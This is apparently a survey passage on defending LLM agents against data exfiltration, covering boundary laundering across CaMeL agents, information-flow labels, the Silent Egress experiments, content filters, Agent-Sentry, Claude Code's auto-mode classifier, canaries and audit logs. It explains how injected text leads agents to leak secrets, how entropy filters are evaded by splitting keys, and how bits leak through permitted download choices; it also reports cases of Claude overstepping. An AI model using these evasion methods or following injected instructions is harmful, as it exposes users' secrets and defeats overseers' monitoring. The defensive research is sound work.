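*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how a handover between agents can undo the protection each has separately. In its example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, and a notification agent sends the message. An attacker has put an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address.

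All three agents used CaMeL. The database agent and the coordinator treated the records as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator's requests as coming from its user. The injected instruction therefore reached the notification agent's planning model, which added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any group of agents arranged this way is vulnerable to it if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can include tool results in their requests to each other.

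The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL passes data in labelled variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can use without reading their contents.

The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, the average completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower with separate CaMeL agents than with unprotected ones, and another 3.2 points lower with multi-CaMeL. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

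Peters-Gill and colleagues set no data policies in these tests. They measured whether an attacker could add steps to a plan, not whether a legitimate step could send secret data to the wrong person. But Multi-CaMeL passes the labels between agents, so an operator could add a secrecy rule.

The table gives a judgement of what different handovers could leak between a private agent and a web agent.

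| What passes between them | From private agent to web agent | From web agent to private agent |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Any secret the private agent has read | Instructions |
| A choice from a fixed list | A few bits each time | A misleading choice |
| A labelled variable | Any secret in it, if a web tool may open it | False information, but no new steps |
| A file | Everything in the file, including hidden text | Instructions, and harmful code if the agent runs it |

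The most useful handovers tend to be risky. A private agent that is stuck on an error may need to search the web for the error message, which may contain a customer's name or part of the code. Multi-CaMeL can pass the message as a variable, but a secrecy rule should stop the search tool from sending it until someone removes the private details or approves the search. If the web agent needs only a choice of topic from a fixed list, no approval is necessary, though many such choices together can still reveal a secret.

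### Wrong labels

Costa and colleagues assume that the labels are assigned correctly. To label an email, for example, they infer who may read it from its sender and recipients, though they acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. If a label permits too many readers, the agent can leak data without breaking a rule, while a label that permits too few only blocks legitimate work.

FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted and public by default. If a user pastes an access key into the chat, the secrecy rule would let the agent publish it unless somebody changed the default. FIDES also trusts tool descriptions, where the ContextLeak attack put its misleading text. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injected instructions in it. This would make more tasks possible, but a document containing an attack that the classifier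 missed would also be marked as trusted.

Policies can contain mistakes too. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumed an honest policy author, and that none handled errors in writing the policy. One study in the survey tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69% and 98.6% were easy to get around, depending on the type of bypass.

### Code that labels do not follow

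CaMeL's interpreter can follow a value through the program it runs, but not through a separate program that the agent starts in a shell. This is a serious limitation for coding agents. A package install command contains no secrets, so a rule that checks only the command's label would allow it. The package's install script could then send out private files without any labelled value passing through the agent.

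The cautious solution in Costa and colleagues' model is to give a tool's result the combined label of everything the tool might have read, which for a shell means every file in the sandbox. This is safe for data that returns to the agent, but it would block most of the agent's outbound actions after the first command. It also does nothing about data that the command itself sends over the network.

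For a coding agent, it is more practical to label the whole sandbox than to track each value. If the sandbox contains a file that only Ana and Ben may read, the egress proxy should allow only destinations where nobody else could read what arrives. Work intended for the public can run in another sandbox without the private file. This approach is much cruder, but it also covers programs that the agent's software can't inspect.

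### Users who approve exceptions

Strict rules block some legitimate work, so these systems need a way to make exceptions. CaMeL prompts the user to approve them, which works only if the user pays attention. Willison doubts that ordinary users should have to think about security policies, and notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was tired.

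Better defaults reduce how often the system asks for approval, and each approval can also be narrower. In Commey's system, an approval covers one request on one object, expires, and works only once, so an agent can't get approval to send a harmless file and then replace its contents or change the recipient. The system asked for approval 8 times in 46 ordinary operations, which is tolerable for occasional work but would soon be tiresome in a long session.

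Labels can make approval requests easier to judge. Before Ana decides whether to post a comment, the harness could show her that it draws on a price list only she and Ben may read, that a public web page may have influenced it, and that anyone will be able to see it. She could still approve it by mistake, but she would no longer have to remember what the agent had read.

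## Detecting exfiltration in traffic and agent behaviour

Filters, labels and approval requests act before data leaves. If they fail, somebody has to notice the transfer, and the agent's reply may give no sign of it. An agent can send a user's key to a stranger and still return the summary the user asked for.

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay built a test to measure how often a web page could get an agent to leak a secret. The agent used Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. In each run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The software put the page's text and metadata into the same context as the secret, and the page included instructions to send the secret to an outside server.

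The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%, the agent contacted the attacker's server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply looked harmless, so a monitor that read only replies would have missed them.

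In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. This shows that the planted instructions caused the leaks, but it doesn't rule out false alarms from traffic monitoring, because the researchers knew which server to look for and a defender usually doesn't.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 99% of runs when it had to send the secret whole and in 77% when it had to send it in pieces. The paper also reports Leak@*k*, the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first *k* requests. For split secrets, Leak@1 is 0.263 and Leak@3 is 0.158. Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1 under this definition, because a run with sensitive data in its first request also has it in its first three. At least one figure must be wrong, or the researchers measured something else. Their claim that splitting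 reduces leakage in a single request by 73% depends on the Leak@1 figure, so it is doubtful.

### Comparing prompt, network and content defences

Lan and colleagues then tested several defences, with 30 runs each, against instructions in the body of the page.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt telling the model to ignore instructions from the web | 66.7% | 66.7% |
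| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist worked even though the agent tried to send the data every time. But the attacker's domain was not on the list, so the test didn't cover the harder case of an attacker with an account at an approved service. The test of the suspicious-address filter was also easy, because the filter refused any path containing "collect" and the attacker's address contained that word.

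The results for the two content filters are hard to explain, because the filters act after the agent has made a request and so should not have reduced how often it tried to send the secret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded the secret, but an encoded secret would have passed the word filter and left the sandbox. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings while the other filter was active, but they describe no way for it to know about that filter. These two rows are therefore poor evidence that content inspection works.

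The experiment also favoured the attacker by placing the secret directly in the model's context and using a system prompt that contained little besides the tool format. The researchers expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but recent Claude models have resisted injected instructions much better than the tested model did. The 88.1% figure is therefore not an estimate for current products. The finding about replies probably applies more widely, because an agent can usually make a request without mentioning it in its reply.

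### Searching requests for secrets

Content inspection searches outgoing requests for known secrets, common key formats or strings that look random. The last method usually relies on Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string uses its different characters. If *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of character *i*, the entropy in bits per character is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The filter in *Silent Egress* flagged values longer than ten characters with an entropy above 4 bits per character. The entropy of a string of *n* characters is at most log₂ *n* bits per character, reached when every character is different. Since log₂ 16 is 4, no string of 16 characters or fewer can exceed the threshold, however random it is. An attacker could get a 40-character key past the filter by sending it in three pieces.

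Splitting may not be necessary. The paper's example, a 20-character key, has an entropy of about 3.85 bits per character, so the filter would let it through whole. A lower threshold would catch it but would also flag more ordinary text, because long English sentences have slightly more than 4 bits per character by this measure.

Searching for an exact secret causes few false alarms, but it misses encoded or split copies, as in the two attacks that got past Commey's system. A filter can catch pieces sent in order if it joins successive requests to the same destination before searching them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a related method that estimates, after each reply, how much the agent has leaked so far. That method doesn't cover credentials in tool-call arguments, where the agent in *Silent Egress* put the data it sent.

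Data can also be hidden in a message's characters, formatting or wording. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter that rewrites messages to destroy such signals. It removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts data fields in a standard order. Stricter stages standardise spacing, punctuation and synonyms, and in one, a language model rephrases the whole message.

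When every stage of the filter was enforced, Metere's test programs recovered no hidden data from the text channels. Under the default settings, all the data hidden in spacing, punctuation and synonym choices still got through, though the filter flagged every attempt. The stricter stages are not enforced by default because they could damage legitimate code and tables. They would therefore be of little use for a coding agent, whose output usually has to arrive exactly as written. Metere, who works for the software company Enclawed, wrote both the attacks and the defences, so the results mainly show that each stage removes the signals it was designed to remove.

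### Leaking a key through permitted choices

An agent can also leak information through a series of requests that are each normal. Suppose it holds a key of 40 random characters, each drawn from 64 symbols. Each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the key holds 240 bits. Suppose the agent is also allowed to download from 16 addresses, and an outsider can see which one it chooses, perhaps through public download counts. Each choice carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 60 downloads reveal the entire key. A content filter can't detect this because the requests contain no part of the key.

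Metere notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, so an operator can only limit the rate of leakage. Metere's filter gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits, which refills at a fixed speed, and delays or cancels messages once the allowance runs out.

A rate limit protects a key if the key expires before enough of it has leaked. At one download a minute, the agent in the example could leak 60 bits in fifteen minutes, which is a quarter of the key. If the key has expired by then, those bits are useless to the attacker, but a key valid for a year would leak completely in an hour. Documents are much harder to steal this way, because a one-megabyte file holds about 8 million bits and would take 2 million downloads.

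Such a strict limit is impractical for installing packages, which can take hundreds of requests. An operator can instead serve packages from an internal mirror, so that outsiders can't observe which ones the agent requests.

### Learning an agent's normal behaviour

A monitor can also learn how an agent normally works and flag departures. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a system that records the user's request and every tool call, along with the source of each argument in the call. Before a call that changes or sends something, Agent-Sentry applies up to three checks:

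1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of the arguments with earlier runs. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. If the call is unclear, Agent-Sentry looks up details such as recipients and account numbers in a list from earlier harmless runs. A known value from a trusted source may go ahead.
3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request.

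In one example, a user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells the agent to email Lily, a genuine contact. A list of approved recipients would allow the email. Agent-Sentry blocks the call because it traces the address to untrusted text and its language model finds that the user never asked for an email.

According to the paper's abstract, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. However, the researchers built the rules and the list of known values from the same runs they used for the test, to match the information available to people who write policies for competing systems. The results on new runs are more useful to an operator.

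| Version and test | Injections blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, tested on the runs used to build them | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules, tested on held-out runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Learned classifier, tested on held-out runs | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Learned classifier, held-out runs from the researchers' own larger benchmark | 96.8% | 96.4% |

In the third row, the learned classifier had only the 126 harmless runs from the two public benchmarks to work with. It did much better with the larger collection, which had 3,299 harmless runs. Agents working on GitHub were among the hardest to monitor, because their legitimate work often uses details from issues that strangers wrote. On held-out runs, the rules allowed only 76.9% of harmless GitHub tasks.

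Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. It checks some of these claims against the original text, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on the agent's reports. It also does not examine the agent's final answer, so it would miss data hidden in an image address, as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot.

Behaviour alone sometimes isn't enough to distinguish harmless activity from the activity a monitor is meant to detect. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, describes an agent and an ordinary script that run the same commands and connect in the same pattern. They differ only in the remote service they connect to, so a detector that ignores the service will flag both or neither. Similarly, an upload to an attacker's account at an approved service can look identical to an upload to the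 user's account unless the monitor records which account received it.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is hostile and a monitor matches Agent-Sentry's best-known figures, catching 94.3% of hostile runs and wrongly flagging 4.9% of harmless ones. It would raise about 490 false alerts per 10,000 runs, and about one alert in 520 would be real.

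| Hostile runs | Real alerts at 94.3% blocked, 95.1% allowed | Real alerts at 93.2% blocked, 87.1% allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 139 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 1,385 |

At the lowest attack rate, half the alerts would be real only if the monitor flagged about one in 10,600 harmless runs. Catching the 5.7% of attacks it misses would barely change the share of alerts that are real.

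False alerts also do more harm when a monitor blocks actions automatically, as Agent-Sentry does. An analyst may dismiss a false alert in a few minutes, but a wrongly blocked action may leave a user with an unfinished task.

Combining weak signals can make detection more precise. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that behavioural detectors raised far too many alerts when used alone, but became precise when the system gave rarer signals more weight and added up the signals for each person, device or service. An agent contacting a new site may mean little by itself, but it deserves more attention if the agent has just installed an unfamiliar package and read a credentials file for the first time.

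### Asking people to approve actions

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently read some requests more closely than others.

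Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not protecting their own code, so developers might be more careful in real work. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, and it suggests that asking for permission more often makes each answer less reliable. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

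### Letting a model approve actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code have started in this mode by default since version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents persuasive text from the agent or a poisoned web page from influencing the classifier directly. The classifier first runs a fast, deliberately strict check, then a slower check on whatever the first one flags. Claude Code allows some actions, such as editing files in the project folder, without running the classifier.

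The results vary a great deal with the test.

| Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| Tasks with deliberately varied and often vague instructions | 81% | BestHub |

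The 17% is nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The second check cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on ordinary work at Anthropic, but it raises the share of exfiltration attempts that get through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

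The last row comes from a stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked. Some of the 142 never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of those that did. The tasks involved cleaning up code branches and files, cancelling jobs and restarting services, so the test shows how much the classifier depends on clear instructions but doesn't measure how well it stops data theft.

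Auto mode did much better against injected instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest models, so the classifier added little protection in this test. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation and suggests testing with a malicious third-party package.

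Anthropic has since told the classifier never to approve exfiltration, even if the user requests it. The classifier also checks whether a code upload is going to a public or private repository. These rules could help in cases like Anthropic's phishing exercise, but the classifier still has to recognise that a particular upload is exfiltration.

### Planting fake secrets

A canary, or honeytoken, is a fake credential or document with no legitimate use. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to the security researcher Lance Spitzner, whose examples included fake accounts, files and database records. Juels and Rivest later proposed fake password entries that alert the server if a thief tries to log in with one.

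Canaries, such as fake keys, cause fewer false alerts because ordinary work rarely requires accessing them. An egress filter can search outgoing requests for the fake key, or the service that issued the key can raise an alarm when somebody uses it. Encoding the key may hide it from the filter, but the attacker has to decode it before using it, so the service's alarm still works.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* describes a design that puts only fake credentials in the text the model reads and keeps the real ones with the software that runs its tools. If a fake credential appears in the agent's output, something has probably led the agent to reveal it. The placeholders that credential brokers give agents could serve the same purpose, because they should never appear in a request to an unapproved service.

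A canary key, which raises an alarm when someone uses it, reveals a theft only after it has happened, and an attacker who takes only a customer list may never touch the key. An overeager agent may also set off a false alarm by trying a canary key it found, though an operator would probably want to know about that too.

Canary documents are less dependable than fake keys. Many alert their owner by contacting a server when opened. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that this fails if the thief opens the file offline or a service removes its active content. Services that feed documents to language models typically remove that content, so an agent that sends out only a document's text would not trigger the alert.

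### Judging intent or fixing boundaries

Pearl concluded from Lasso's attacks on NemoClaw that egress policies "cannot evaluate intent" and that a fixed allowlist is fundamentally insufficient. Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its phishing exercise and the Cowork uploads. It says the model's defences had nothing anomalous to catch in either case, and that the deterministic boundary is what an attack hits when every probabilistic defence has missed it.

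Pearl is right that an allowlist can't distinguish a useful pull request from data theft on the same site. But Lasso's attacks show how unreliable judgments of intent can be. OpenClaw recognised the first attack too late and missed the second. An attacker can control much of the evidence behind such a judgment.

Anthropic's position also has a weakness. Cowork's allowlist was a fixed boundary, but the files still got out because Anthropic had made it too broad. A flaw in a fixed rule allows the same attack every time until somebody corrects it. Once the rule is corrected, an attacker can't get past it just by retrying, though retrying might work against a classifier that misses 5.7% of attempts.

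Fixed rules work better than a model's judgment for anything an operator can specify in advance, such as which accounts an agent may use and which credentials it can reach. Some decisions are harder to specify, such as whether a bug report for a public project reveals too much about a customer. A model that judges the content is useful for these, as long as its mistakes can't expose a key or open a route to an unapproved account.

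Judging each action separately can also miss a leak that takes several actions, as in Elad Meged's attacks on build pipelines. A fixed rule can help here too, such as never publishing a command's output automatically.

### What isolation hides from security teams

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs and connections on each computer. When customers asked why theirs couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic explained that the virtual machine that confines Claude also blocks the software's access. The software can detect Cowork only as a single opaque process.

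Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A security team could learn of a theft only after someone exports and reads the logs. The proxy that handles the sandbox's traffic could report requests as they happen, but it would not record what the agent did with files inside the virtual machine.

Logs kept inside the sandbox can also help an attacker. Pearl notes that the script in Lasso's second attack could have read OpenShell's record of outbound connections and used it to find other open routes. The operator should send log entries to storage that the agent can't read or change.

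Researchers have given little attention to detecting exfiltration in traffic and agent behaviour. Of the 39 papers on execution security that Rashidi surveyed, one was mainly about recording and auditing what agents do, and one was about controlling outbound traffic.

### What a log must record

Logs should record refused requests as well as successful ones. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to use a forbidden function. A gate in front of the service refused it seven times and recorded the attempts. The requests never reached the service, so its log showed none of them.

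The following records would answer the main questions after a suspected leak.

| Record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| The user's request and everything the agent read, with sources | Where the instruction came from |
| Every tool call, with its full arguments and result | What the agent tried to do |
| Every outbound request and name lookup, allowed or refused, with the program, full address and size | What may have left, and by which route |
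| The account that each credential belongs to | Who received the data |
| Every approval, with the exact text shown to the person or classifier | Why the action went ahead |
| The versions of the policy, model and software in use | Which rules applied at the time |
| Changes to instruction files, memories and scheduled jobs | Whether the attack could continue |

Each entry also needs a time and a session number that the harness, proxy and connectors share, so an investigator can match a request in the proxy's log to the tool call that caused it. The account is especially important because without it, the uploads from Cowork would appear only as permitted requests to Anthropic's API.

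A log this detailed contains private documents and possibly credentials, which makes it worth stealing. The operator can replace each known credential in the log with a fingerprint, a value calculated from the credential using a separate secret key. An investigator could then check whether a request contained a particular credential, even though the log does not store it. The fingerprint would not match an encoded or partial copy of the credential, so the operator may also need to keep full requests for a short time, encrypted and readable by only a few people.

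Language models can help search these records, but their alerts need checking. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that when models correctly identified an attack, they usually explained it accurately. The models also flagged many harmless events, particularly those involving unusual names or large amounts of activity, both of which are common when a coding agent installs packages.

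Routine downloads also belong in the log, in the order they happened. In the example of the 40-character key, the order of the 60 permitted downloads would be the only record of what the agent leaked.
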